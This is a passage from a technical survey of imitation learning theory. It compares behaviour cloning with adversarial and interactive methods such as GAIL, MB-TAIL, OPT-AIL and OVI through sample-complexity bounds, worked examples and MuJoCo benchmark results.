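The clearest results on finite data are for tabular problems, where the number of states |S| is finite and the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state at each step. A cloned policy copies the expert's action wherever the N expert trajectories include that state at that step, and picks an arbitrary action elsewhere.

Suppose the expert is in some state at step h with probability p. All N expert trajectories miss that state at that step with probability (1−p)^N. The chance that the learner meets the state and has no recorded action for it is therefore p(1−p)^N, which is less than 1/N. Summing over states gives at most a |S|/N chance of an unfamiliar state at any one step. This can happen at any of the H steps and reduce the total reward by up to H, so the gap between the learner's and the expert's expected reward is at most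 of order |S|H²/N.

Nived Rajaraman and colleagues proved this bound in 2020 and also showed that, in the worst case, no offline method can do better. Their worst case has one common state, many rare ones and a bad state from which there is no escape. After the expert's action, the next state is drawn at random regardless of the current state, and each rare state has probability 1/(N+1). At any given step, about 37% of the rare states are then missing from the demonstrations. A learner that reaches one of them has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves it in the bad state for the rest of the episode. A better training method can't help if it uses the same demonstrations, because they don't show the right action in those states.

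A learner that knows the environment's dynamics, or can interact with the environment, has more information than one limited to demonstrations, but the standard analysis of methods that match the expert's distribution shows little benefit from it. With N trajectories, the expert's distribution at each step can be estimated to within about √(|S|/N). The analysis adds this error over the H steps of an episode to get a bound of H√(|S|/N). When there are fewer trajectories than states, this bound exceeds H and guarantees nothing.

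Yet matching often works with a single trajectory. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* tests this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with one trajectory and four episode lengths.

| Steps in the episode | Gap for cloning | Gap for total-variation matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Negative gaps mean that the learner slightly outscored the expert. For cloning, doubling the episode from 500 to 1,000 steps multiplied the gap by 4.5, and doubling it again multiplied the gap by 2.5. The opening task shows the same pattern, with growth changing from quadratic to linear once most episodes end in failure. At 100 steps, cloning already performed well, and adversarial imitation's environment interactions brought no improvement.

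### How later steps guide the policy in states nobody demonstrated

To explain the Hopper results, the same paper defines a class of tasks with reachable bad absorbing states. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to the good states, each with some positive probability. Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state, from which no action leads back to a good state. The bad states are like those of a robot that has fallen over. Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case for offline learning also belongs to this class.

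The paper analyses total-variation matching. At each step, this method compares the learner's probability of each state-action pair with how often that pair occurs in the demonstrations, and it minimises the sum of the absolute differences over all steps. The paper proves that the method's gap in these tasks is at most of order min(1, √(|S|/N)), whatever the horizon. A learner with one demonstration may lose about one step's reward, even in an episode of 2,000 steps.

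A two-step example shows how this is possible. It has two good states, s1 and s2, and one bad state. An episode starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability, and the expert's action leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. The learner has two demonstrations. One goes from s1 to s1 and the other from s1 to s2, so neither shows what to do in s2 at the first step.

In s2, a cloned policy picks an action at random. It starts in s2 in half of its episodes and picks the wrong action in half of those, so a quarter of its episodes fail. Each failure loses the reward from both steps, so the gap is 0.5.

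For matching, let β be the probability that the policy takes the expert's action in s2 at the first step, and suppose it copies the expert wherever it has a demonstration. The mismatch at the first step is 1 for every β, because the demonstrations never start in s2 and the learner can't avoid starting there. At the second step, the demonstrations are in s1 half the time and in s2 half the time, and never in the bad state. The learner is in each good state with probability 0.25(1+β) and in the bad one with probability 0.5(1−β). The mismatch at this step is therefore 1−β, and the total is 2−β. The total is minimized only at β = 1, where the policy always takes the expert's action in s2, so the gap is zero.

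The demonstrations never show the right action in s2 at the first step, but they do show that the expert is never in the bad state later. A learner that knows where each action leads can work backwards from this to the right action. The evidence is stronger in a longer episode, because a wrong action at step h creates a mismatch at each of the remaining H−h steps. Only the last step has no later step to guide it, and the whole remaining gap comes from that step. Behaviour cloning can't use this evidence, because its loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each recorded action, and no term depends on where an action leads.

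The paper tested the result on a task with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions. With one demonstration and 1,000 steps, cloning had a gap of 998.9 and matching had a gap of 0.71. Matching's gap stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 as the horizon increased from 100 to 2,000 steps. Its estimate of the expert's distribution was necessarily very inaccurate throughout, because a single trajectory puts all the weight at each step on one of the 19 good states. However, the estimate correctly put no weight on the bad state, which the expert never enters, and only this mattered for performance.

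Three assumptions limit how far this result carries over to a real walker. The analysis assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. A learner that has to discover them needs environment steps, which the bound leaves out. The analysis also assumes that every departure from the expert is fatal, which is too strict for walking, though the proof extends to tasks with several safe actions if the reward depends only on the state. Finally, it assumes that optimisation reaches a near-perfect minimum. The bound divides any optimisation error by the smallest probability of getting from one good state to another under the learned policy, and that probability could be tiny. In the paper's experiments, the ratio stayed near 0.43 at every horizon, but the paper does not explain why gradient methods find such good solutions.

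### Where matching loses its advantage

The effect disappears if actions don't affect later states. For example, a machine's dial might show one setting for the whole episode, with the operator earning 1 at each step for pressing the button for that setting. Pressing the wrong button changes nothing. Later states therefore contain no information about earlier actions, and the matching problem splits into H unrelated problems, one for each step.

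Matching can go wrong even in states that the demonstrations cover. Suppose two settings are equally likely, and four of ten demonstrations show the first setting while six show the second. The learner sees the first setting 50% of the time but is trying to match a frequency of 40%. The total mismatch is 0.2 if it always presses the correct button, and also 0.2 if it presses the wrong one on a fifth of its visits to the first setting. Matching therefore does not favour the correct policy, although the other has a gap of 0.1 per step. Behaviour cloning makes no errors here because it needs only one demonstration of the correct button in each setting.

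For this class of tasks, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* proves that the gap of total-variation matching can be as large as H√(|S|/N), up to a constant, so the standard analysis is tight. The paper considers such tasks rare in practice, which seems fair for robots but less obvious for a task like sorting parts on a conveyor, where one decision hardly affects the next.

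The table below compares the worst-case bounds for 100 states and 100 steps. The figures omit constant factors and are capped at 100, the maximum gap. The last column covers MIMIC-MD, a matching method by Rajaraman and colleagues that uses known dynamics to estimate the expert's distribution more accurately.

| Expert trajectories | Cloning | Total-variation matching | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
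| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Cloning's bound matches that of total-variation matching at a million trajectories, or |S|H² in general, and is smaller beyond that point. It shrinks as 1/N, while the matching bound shrinks only as 1/√N, because estimating a frequency takes more data than learning which action goes with which state. In tasks with bad absorbing states, the bounds don't cross until |S|H⁴, or ten billion trajectories, when both gaps are around 0.0001. MIMIC-MD improves on cloning's bound in every row where cloning's bound is below 100, so the slow rate comes from the simple estimator, not from matching in general. But Rajaraman and colleagues proved that matching can't bring the worst-case gap below order H|S|/N, even with known dynamics.

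### Cloning with a shared policy

All the tabular bounds above let the correct action in a state change from one step to the next. In practice, imitation learners usually apply the same policy throughout. A walker trained by behaviour cloning, for example, uses a single network at every step. Foster and colleagues showed that this makes a large difference to the theory.

The simplest case needs only counting. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of deterministic policies, and the expert's own policy is in the set. It discards every candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. Take a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction q of the expert's episodes. It survives N recorded trajectories with probability (1−q)^N. For q = 0.1 and N = 100, that is about 0.00003. With high probability, then, the survivors all have q of order log|Π|/N or less. An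 episode with a departure loses at most H, so the gap is at most of order

H log|Π| / N.

This bound has one factor of H, where the classical bound has two. The classical argument first bounds the error rate per step by log|Π|/N, then multiplies by H to bound the share of episodes with an error. Each of these inequalities can be tight, but not for the same policy. The first is tight when errors clump together, so that a few episodes are wrong from beginning to end, and the second is tight when errors are spread out, one to an episode.

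Foster and colleagues proved the general version for cloning with the logarithmic loss. With probability at least 1−p, the gap is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/p)/N, where R is the largest possible return. If the total return can't exceed 1, as in a task with a single reward for success, the horizon no longer appears in the bound. Their proof treats cloning as fitting the distribution of whole trajectories. Imperfect training also weakens this result less than it weakens the counting argument. If training minimises the plain error count only to within ε, the gap can still be as large as RHε, whereas minimising the logarithmic loss to within ε adds only about Rε to the gap.

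This is consistent with the opening task, where the error rate was 1% at every horizon. But a shared network's error rate should fall as episodes get longer, because it learns from every recorded action and a trajectory ten times as long contains ten times as many. If each step has its own policy, longer episodes give no single policy more data. The logarithm of |Π| is then H times larger and the quadratic bound returns, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. For 100 states, 100 steps, two actions and 100,000 trajectories, sharing one table across all steps cuts the order of cloning's bound from 10 to about 0.07. This is well below the figure of 3 for matching, although the matching analysis didn't assume a shared policy and might improve if it did.

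With very few demonstrations, the new bound is as uninformative as the old one, because it exceeds H when N is smaller than log|Π|. It therefore does not contradict the Hopper results with one trajectory or weaken the case for matching when demonstrations are scarce and mistakes are unrecoverable.

The expert must also be deterministic. If it is stochastic, the worst-case gap is of order H√(log|Π|/N), and the number of trajectories needed to hold the gap at a fixed level grows as H². Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert doesn't remove this quadratic growth. The growth becomes linear if no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount. Human demonstrators are never perfectly consistent, so the weaker result for stochastic experts applies to them.

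### Tests on walking, a video game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was 1 at every horizon. A flat line on their plots therefore corresponds to a gap that grows linearly with the horizon in the original units. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert's policy.

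On Walker2d, a two-dimensional, two-legged walker, cloning's scaled gap was largely independent of the horizon. On BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer episodes supply more data. These are good tests of the horizon claim because the tasks get no harder with length. Walking for 500 steps, for example, requires the same skill as walking for 50.

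In the language test, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The gap did grow with length, even though the transformer shares its parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings need a more complex policy, which increases log|Π|. As a rough check, they measured the size of the expert network's weights, which is only a proxy for the policy's complexity, and found that it increased with the horizon. The gap also grew with length in a driving game with obstacles, but less. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any growth of the gap with H can be attributed to a growing policy class unless someone measures that class independently.

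They also compared the logarithmic loss with squared error. The two did about equally well on the walker, as expected, because they nearly coincide for a Gaussian policy. Held-out loss predicted a policy's eventual return better with the logarithmic loss than with squared error, where some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but quite different returns.

### Which interactive learners the lower bound covers

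Foster and colleagues pair their guarantee with a lower bound of order H/N for both offline learners and learners that query the expert in each of N episodes, as DAgger does. The bound holds in an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where any single mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1. Expert queries therefore can't guarantee an improvement over cloning for every policy class.

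The dial machine shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose one of two settings is rare, with probability 1/N. About 37% of the time, N demonstrations never include it, and the learner has to guess which button goes with it. If the guess is wrong, the learner errs at every step of an episode with that setting, so the expected gap is about 0.18H/N. Letting the learner query the expert doesn't help, because it is just as likely to never see the rare setting in N episodes of its own.

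This comparison does not cover GAIL, which never queries the expert. Foster and colleagues say only that they believe GAIL can improve on offline learning in some situations and not in others. However, they state that their lower bound holds even for a learner that knows the dynamics, and such a learner could simulate any number of environment steps. So in the particular environment the bound concerns, no amount of interaction reduces GAIL's error below order H/N. The bound does not prevent improvement in an environment with bad absorbing states, where matching has a provable advantage.

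Querying the expert still has some advantages. If each step has its own policy, DAgger's bound is smaller than cloning's whenever the expert could recover from a mistake with little loss of reward. Foster and colleagues also construct an example, which they call contrived, where one state reveals which policy the expert is following. The expert never visits that state, so neither cloning nor DAgger discovers it, but a learner that deliberately explores could visit it and identify the expert's policy almost at once.

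### Continuous actions

The counting argument relies on the learner matching the expert's every action in most episodes. That is realistic for a game with nine buttons. When the action is a motor force, the learner is always slightly off, so the fraction q of episodes with a disagreement is 1 and the argument gives no useful bound.

How errors grow depends on whether the environment shrinks or amplifies small deviations. If each step shrinks the distance between the learner's state and the expert's, the errors stay small. If each step multiplies that distance by 1.1, the errors grow exponentially, which is far worse than quadratic growth. A deviation of 0.001 then becomes about 0.12 after 50 steps and nearly 14 after 100.

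*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length even when the dynamics and the expert are both smooth, stable and deterministic, if the learned policy is similarly simple. When the dynamics may be unstable, no method without interaction can avoid exponential growth, including cloning, offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning from recordings. This is the strongest theoretical argument for interaction in robotics because it rules out every offline alternative, but it doesn't show that GAIL in particular succeeds where they fail.

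The same paper also identifies ways for cloning to avoid compounding error. One is to use a more sophisticated policy representation. Another is to use plain cloning with expert demonstrations that are spread out enough. Demonstrations in which the expert makes small errors and recovers are therefore more useful than flawless ones. This may partly explain why cloning did well on Walker2d, which has continuous actions but is not necessarily a worst-case system.

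Another approach is to make the actions discrete, as many robot models built on transformers do. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, studied what this costs. Rounding every action to one of a finite set introduces an error of average size e, which more demonstrations can't reduce. They assume stable dynamics, meaning that two runs with slightly different actions stay close together. They also assume a smooth policy, in the sense that its action probabilities change little between nearby states. For a random expert, the gap is then of order

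H√(log|Π|/N) + H²e.

For H = 100 and e = 0.001, the rounding term is 10. Cao and Xie can reduce it to order He, or 0.1, by also learning a model of the dynamics. The learner plans its actions inside the model, starting from the real initial state, and then carries them out without observing the real state again. This keeps the policy on familiar states, but it relies heavily on stability and an accurate model.

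The method of rounding actions also matters. Dividing each action dimension into equal bins guarantees a small error for every action. A learned set of representative actions may have a small average error on the expert's data and still map two nearly identical actions to very different representatives. Cao and Xie construct a case with stable dynamics and a smooth expert in which such a scheme loses a constant fraction of the total return, however small its average error. The failure appears only when the policy runs, so it is hard to detect from recordings.

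### Policies the learner cannot represent

The favourable results for cloning also assume realizability, which often fails. A small network may have to imitate a large one, or a robot with a camera may have to imitate a person who could see more. Foster and colleagues show that if the best available policy has an error rate of ε on the expert's states, cloning that minimises the error count can again have a gap of order εH². The logarithmic loss avoids the extra factor of H only if some policy in the class is close to the expert over whole trajectories, which is a much stronger requirement in a long task.

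In this situation the choice of objective matters even with unlimited data. Suppose a walker's network is too small to copy the expert and can learn only two policies. The first errs on 1% of steps, and every error is a fall. The second errs on 5% of steps, but each error is a harmless stumble that loses one step's reward. Cloning selects the first because it agrees with the expert more often. Over 1,000 steps the first policy earns 99, while the second would earn 950. Occupancy matching selects the second, whose occupancy distance from the expert is 0.05, compared with 0.90 for the first. In Xu, Li and Yu's analysis of GAIL, a weak policy class likewise adds to the error bound only the smallest distance that any of its policies can achieve on the data. A learner can't measure that distance without running its policies, so here environment interaction provides information that no quantity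 of demonstrations could.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, name this inability to represent the expert as one of two main causes of cloning's failures, along with compounding error, citing 2025 work by Nicolas Espinosa-Dice and colleagues. Their own result concerns what the learner needs to represent. An expert may choose between equally good actions for reasons that don't affect the return, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right depending on the colour of the sky. A policy that copies the expert has to represent this habit, but the expert's Q-function, which gives the expected return of each action, does not have to.

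Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a class of functions that contains the expert's Q-function. It learns the policy one step of the episode at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far up to step h, and query the expert for its action in each state reached.
2. Find the Q-function in the class that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's.
3. Make the actions that this function rates highly more probable, and return to the second stage many times.
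4. Average the resulting policies, fix the result as the policy for step h, and move on to the next step.

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions, however complex the expert's policy is, but the bound also grows at least as fast as H⁵, where H is the horizon.

Viano and colleagues also prove that an offline learner can't have the same guarantee. Even with only two candidate Q-functions and two-step episodes, it may need on the order of |S|/ε trajectories, where ε is the target gap. For 1,000 states and a gap of 0.1, that is around 10,000 trajectories. OVI solves the same tasks with a single query in a state the expert never visits.

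In experiments on four simulated control tasks, the expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learner's had 2 to 64 units per layer. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive ones had ten rounds of queries. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Their returns fell as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still did well with two units per layer. DAgger also queries the expert, so its decline shows that interaction alone was not enough when the learner was still trained to copy every action.

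OVI queries the expert throughout, and GAIL never does, so neither the guarantee nor the experiments apply to adversarial imitation. In another theorem in the paper, closer to GAIL's situation, Viano and colleagues consider a learner that knows the true reward function exactly, as if its discriminator were perfect. In the worst case, it still needs a number of rounds of interaction of order |S| divided by the target gap, even if it may query the expert in every round. The learner knows which states are rewarding but must still learn which actions lead there, either by trying them or by querying the expert.

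## Theory of how many environment interactions are needed

In the two-step example above, the learner could work out the right action in s2 because it knew where each action leads. A learner without that knowledge has to find out by trying each action once in s2. This takes about four episodes on average because only half of all episodes start there.

Expert demonstrations are a poor substitute for interacting with the environment because they show only what follows the expert's own actions. Syed and Schapire's 2007 algorithm estimates the dynamics from demonstrations alone, and *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists what its guarantee requires. For a task with 100 states, 100 steps and four actions, the guarantee requires on the order of 4 × 10^15 expert trajectories to come within 10% of the maximum reward.

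The lower bound from Viano and colleagues showed that knowing the reward doesn't remove the need for trials either, except in a one-step task, where the learner can pick the action with the highest reward.

### Reward error and policy error

From here on, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum. N is the number of expert trajectories, and K is the number of episodes the learner runs.

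Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, split the imitation gap into two parts. Training produces a reward r_k and a policy π_k in each round k, and the final policy is one of these K policies, picked at random. Let G_k(r) be the expert's return minus that of π_k under reward r. The imitation gap is then the average over all rounds of

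G_k(r_true) = [G_k(r_true) − G_k(r_k)] + G_k(r_k).

The part in brackets is the reward error, and the last term is the policy error. Suppose the expert outscores the learner by 0.30 under the true reward but by only 0.22 under the learned one. The policy error is then 0.22, which reinforcement learning can reduce. The remaining 0.08 is the reward error, the part of the gap that the learned reward does not capture.

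The number of demonstrations limits how far the reward error can fall. To choose a reward, the learner estimates the expert's return under each candidate by averaging over the N demonstrations. It reuses the same demonstrations in every round, so longer training does not remove this error. Interaction reduces the policy error, because finding a good policy for r_k requires information about where actions lead. It also averages out the noise in the learner's own returns.

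The two parts already appear separately in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, which covers tasks whose rewards and dynamics are linear in d known features. On the present scale, its bound on the gap is of order

H·d^(3/2)/√K + √H·d/√N.

Running four times as many episodes halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

### The price of a saved demonstration

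The table gives the number of expert trajectories and episodes of interaction that guarantee a gap of ε. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. C_Π, C_R, C_Q and C_P are the logarithms of the numbers of candidate policies, rewards, Q-functions and models of the dynamics. (For OPT-AIL, C_R and C_Q count the candidates for a single step.)

| Method | Expert | Expert trajectories | Episodes of interaction |
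|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, tabular | Deterministic | H·S/ε | 0 |
| Cloning, general | Deterministic | C_Π/ε | 0 |
| Cloning, general | Stochastic | σ_E²·C_Π/ε² | 0 |
| MB-TAIL, tabular | Deterministic | √H·S/ε | H·S²·A/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | Either | C_R/ε² | H²·d·(C_Q + C_R)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | Either | σ_E²·C_R/ε² | σ²·(d·C_P + C_R)/ε² |

σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return between episodes, and σ² is the largest such variance for any policy the learner might run. Neither can exceed 0.25 on this scale. d measures how hard the task is to explore. It is roughly the number of state-action pairs the learner can visit in sequence where, at each new pair, some candidates that agree on all the earlier pairs still disagree. OPT-AIL and MB-AIL define d differently.

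The rates for MB-TAIL come from the original theorem, divided through by the horizon. Li and colleagues list the same rates in their table, but their text gives the interaction count with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². All the entries are worst-case orders that omit constants and minor logarithmic factors, so they are better for comparing methods than for planning an experiment.

With 100 states (S), a horizon of 100 steps, four actions (A) and a target gap (ε) of 0.1, tabular cloning needs about 100,000 expert trajectories. MB-TAIL needs about 10,000, plus about 400 million episodes of environment interaction (40 billion steps). It therefore uses about 4,400 episodes for each expert trajectory it saves. This ratio is roughly S·A/ε, so it rises as the target gap shrinks. For a problem of this size, the MB-TAIL theorem applies only to gaps below 0.01. At 0.01, cloning needs a million expert trajectories,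 while MB-TAIL needs 100,000 plus 40 billion episodes.

Both tabular methods allow a different policy at every step. If the same policy is used at every step, there are 4^100 deterministic policies, C_Π is about 139, and cloning reaches a gap of 0.1 with about 1,400 trajectories and no interaction. MB-TAIL's figures would presumably improve too, since it also learns separate dynamics for each step. Xu and colleagues claim that OPT-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning by a factor of H, but they assume that cloning learns a separate policy for each step, and the factor disappears if the policy is shared.

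### Where MB-TAIL spends its episodes

MB-TAIL works in three stages.

1. It explores without any reward until its model of the dynamics can predict the return of every policy under every possible reward.
2. It clones half of the demonstrations and runs the clone in the environment to estimate the expert's state-action distribution.
3. It finds a policy that matches this distribution inside the learned model, with no further interaction.

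In the second stage, interaction provides data that is nearly as useful as extra demonstrations. Because the expert is deterministic, a clone trained on half of the recordings acts exactly as the expert would in every state that half covers. Any episode that stays within those states is as informative as another expert trajectory. The other half of the recordings supplies an estimate for episodes that leave those states. MB-TAIL adapts this idea from MIMIC-MD, the method for known dynamics that Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*.

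This stage takes only S/ε² episodes, or 10,000 in the example. Nearly all of the 400 million episodes go into the first stage, where the model has H·S²·A, or 4 million, transition probabilities and the bound includes 1/ε², or 100, episodes for each. The model has to be accurate everywhere, even in parts of the environment that no sensible imitator would visit.

Real problems can be much easier than this. On Reset Cliff, a small task designed to be hard for imitation, Xu, Li and colleagues gave every method 100 expert trajectories. MB-TAIL overtook Syed and Schapire's algorithm after about 500 interactions.

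### How MB-AIL and OPT-AIL explore

MB-AIL and OPT-AIL are for tasks with too many states for a table. Each round of MB-AIL has four steps.

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add it to the data.
2. Choose a reward that favours the expert's trajectories over the learner's episodes so far.
3. Keep every model of the dynamics that explains the data nearly as well as the best one does, as measured by log-likelihood.
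4. Find the policy and the surviving model that together promise the highest return under the current reward.

The second step uses a no-regret algorithm, whose choices do almost as well on average as the best single reward chosen in hindsight. This guards against the instability described earlier, where the policy and the reward keep changing in response to each other.

The fourth step makes the learner explore. It is deliberately optimistic about the dynamics. If the chosen model is right, the policy really does earn a high return. If the model is wrong, the next episode tends to go where its predictions fail, and the new data count against it. Either way the episode is useful. The reward part and the dynamics part then appear side by side in the bound on the gap, whose leading terms are

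√(σ²·(d·C_P + C_R)/K) + √(σ_E²·C_R/N).

The dependence on the horizon is only logarithmic. When policies and dynamics are deterministic, both variances are zero, leaving smaller terms in 1/K and 1/N. But the reward-choosing algorithm still contributes an error of order 1/√K, so the number of episodes grows as 1/ε² unless one counts that error separately.

OPT-AIL chooses rewards in much the same way but doesn't model the dynamics. It fits a Q-function to all past episodes, so that the value of each action matches the reward plus the value of the next state. Among functions that fit well, it favours those that predict a high return from the start, which again makes it explore. This requires stronger assumptions about the Q-function class, which must contain the optimal Q-function for every candidate reward and also every function that one update step can produce.

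OPT-AIL's analysis also helps explain a practical shortcut in off-policy versions of GAIL, which train the discriminator on old episodes as well as new ones, even though the old episodes came from earlier policies. Xu and colleagues point out that a standard no-regret algorithm also compares the expert with all past policies.

### Must a successful learner interact?

Li and colleagues also looked for a lower bound on interaction. In their hard case, the learner makes one decision that matters, and its action has two components. The first affects the chance of reaching a state where rewards are available, and the second determines how much reward the learner gets there. The learner can find out which actions reach that state by interacting with the environment, but it never sees the reward, so it needs demonstrations to learn which actions earn more.

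Up to constants, they prove that any method needs at least

N = σ²/ε² and K = σ²·C_P²·exp(−N)/ε².

If σ² = 0.25, C_P = 70 and ε = 0.001, the second formula gives about 1.2 billion episodes with no demonstrations, about 56,000 with 10, and less than one with 21. But under the first formula, any method needs about 250,000 demonstrations to succeed. The second formula therefore gives no meaningful bound on interaction for a learner with enough demonstrations, unless the target gap is nearly as large as σ. The full theorem has another term that shrinks more slowly as N grows, but it is multiplied by ε² and so is small when the target is strict.

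Li and colleagues acknowledge that the interaction bound becomes trivial once N exceeds roughly log(σ·C_P/ε), which they associate with the cloning setting. They describe MB-AIL's use of interaction as optimal when demonstrations are few, but the other half of their theorem implies that no method can reach the target with so few demonstrations.

Viano and colleagues' lower bound doesn't make interaction necessary either, because a learner can satisfy it with expert queries. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, note that cloning can succeed without interaction, so imitation doesn't always require it. Interaction is necessary only under particular conditions, such as the unstable continuous dynamics described earlier. In other settings, the interaction counts in the table apply to imitation by matching, not to imitation in general.

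Zhou and colleagues also prove a rate of 1/ε in both demonstrations and interaction, even with a stochastic expert. Their method penalises large rewards and policies that deviate from a reference policy, which could be a behaviour clone. These penalties make the objective curved, so a small estimation error worsens the objective by only about the square of that error. The guarantee covers the penalised objective, not the ordinary imitation gap. Making the ordinary gap small would require weakening the policy penalty τ as ε shrinks. Because the interaction bound contains 1/(τε), reducing τ in proportion to ε returns the bound to 1/ε².

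### Policies versus rewards

The table also shows that the number of expert demonstrations each method needs depends on what it learns from them. Behaviour cloning uses them to pick one policy out of a class, so the number depends on C_Π. For OPT-AIL and MB-AIL it depends on C_R, because they use demonstrations to judge rewards and learn the rest from interaction.

Suppose the reward for the 100-state task is known to be one of 1,000 candidates. C_R is then about 7, compared with 139 for the policies. If the expert is optimal, its policy is optimal for one of these rewards, which leaves about 1,000 policies to consider instead of 4^100. Which policies these are depends on the dynamics, so the learner has to interact with the environment to identify them.

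With σ_E² = 0.25, the leading terms in the table give these numbers of expert trajectories:

| Target gap | MB-AIL | Cloning, deterministic expert | Cloning, stochastic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170 | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 17,000 | 14,000 | 350,000 |

Matching has a large advantage at the looser target. At the stricter target, cloning a deterministic expert needs slightly fewer demonstrations and no interaction. Matching has the slower rate because, like total-variation matching, it has to estimate an average over a random environment, which cloning doesn't need to do.

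Li and colleagues call this a fundamental gap between the two approaches. MB-TAIL is a counterexample in the tabular case, since it needs only 1/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert. It uses the clone's episodes to measure the randomness of the environment, so the factor of 1/ε² applies to the amount of interaction instead of the number of demonstrations. The gap therefore seems limited to methods that estimate the expert's return or distribution from demonstrations alone.

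In the extreme case of a single candidate reward, imitation becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. GAIL is closer to the opposite extreme because its discriminator is a general-purpose network that can represent a huge range of rewards, so whether C_R is smaller than C_Π has to be tested empirically. Li and colleagues did this by shrinking the networks in MB-AIL on a simulated walker. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced the score to 705. These results fit their account, but they show how large each network must be for training to work, not how many demonstrations training needs.

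### Starting from the expert's states

Most of the interaction in these bounds is used for exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a binary tree in which the expert always goes left. The learned reward may favour the expert's final state and, by accident, another. The reinforcement learning step then has to search for both, although an imitator needs only the first. With 20 steps, there are about a million final states. This is consistent with the polynomial bounds in the table, which depend on the total number of states, because the tree has about two million.

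Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods, including GAIL, can need on the order of A^H interactions in the worst case. They avoid this by starting the learner's episodes in states from the demonstrations. One of their algorithms learns backwards from the end. In the tree, it starts in the state the expert reached before the last step, tries left and right, and keeps the better action. It then starts one step earlier, tries both actions, and follows the policy it has already learned until the end. With 20 decisions and two options each, this takes 40 trials. In general, the number of interactions per iteration grows with the cube of the horizon instead of exponentially.

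A second algorithm learns one policy for all steps by starting from the expert's state at a random time. Both algorithms train decisions only in states the expert visits, so in the worst case the gap grows with H², as it does for cloning.

A learner with resets can still do better than cloning because it sees the consequences of its actions. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, where the learner earns a reward for each step in the top two and the expert stays in the middle. If the policy for step 2 has a 10% chance of slipping down a row and the later policies go straight, a clone loses about 9.9 of 100 possible rewards on average, because it goes straight at step 1 as the expert did. The backward learner learns to go up at step 1 and loses nothing, because a slip then leaves it in the middle row.

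Swamy and colleagues' method, FILTER, starts some episodes in expert states and the rest in the usual way, to limit the compounding of errors. They tested it with 25 demonstrations per task. Plain cloning already matched the expert on the locomotion tasks with that much data, so they made those tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. FILTER found good policies faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five tasks. Starting half of the episodes in expert states worked best for locomotion, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder.

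Resets are a resource separate from demonstrations and ordinary interaction. The learner must be able to place the environment in any recorded state. Many simulators allow this if the recording contains the full state, but a camera image of the scene would not be enough. On a physical robot, someone would have to start the episode with the machine in mid-stride and every joint moving at the recorded speed.

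When resets are impossible, the learner can still use the demonstrations to stay near the expert. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds expert samples to the data that reinforcement learning reuses. Xu and colleagues pretrain the policy and the reward before interaction begins.

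## Benchmark comparisons in simulated control

The bounds above describe worst cases. Most of the experimental evidence comes from a few tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which a jointed figure has to hop, walk or run forward. GAIL became known for its results on these tasks. Later work on the same tasks traced much of behaviour cloning's failure to how researchers had prepared the demonstrations and trained the cloned policies.

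### The 2016 experiment

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks. Three were classic reinforcement learning tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and getting an underpowered car out of a valley. The other six ran in MuJoCo. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other five, a simulated body moves forward. These are Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional, two-legged runner), Ant (a four-legged body) and Humanoid, whose state is described by 376 numbers.

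For each task, they trained an expert with TRPO on the true score, then sampled datasets of several sizes from it. The datasets held 1 to 10 trajectories for the classic tasks, 4 to 25 for most of the MuJoCo tasks and 80 to 240 for Humanoid, with about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory.

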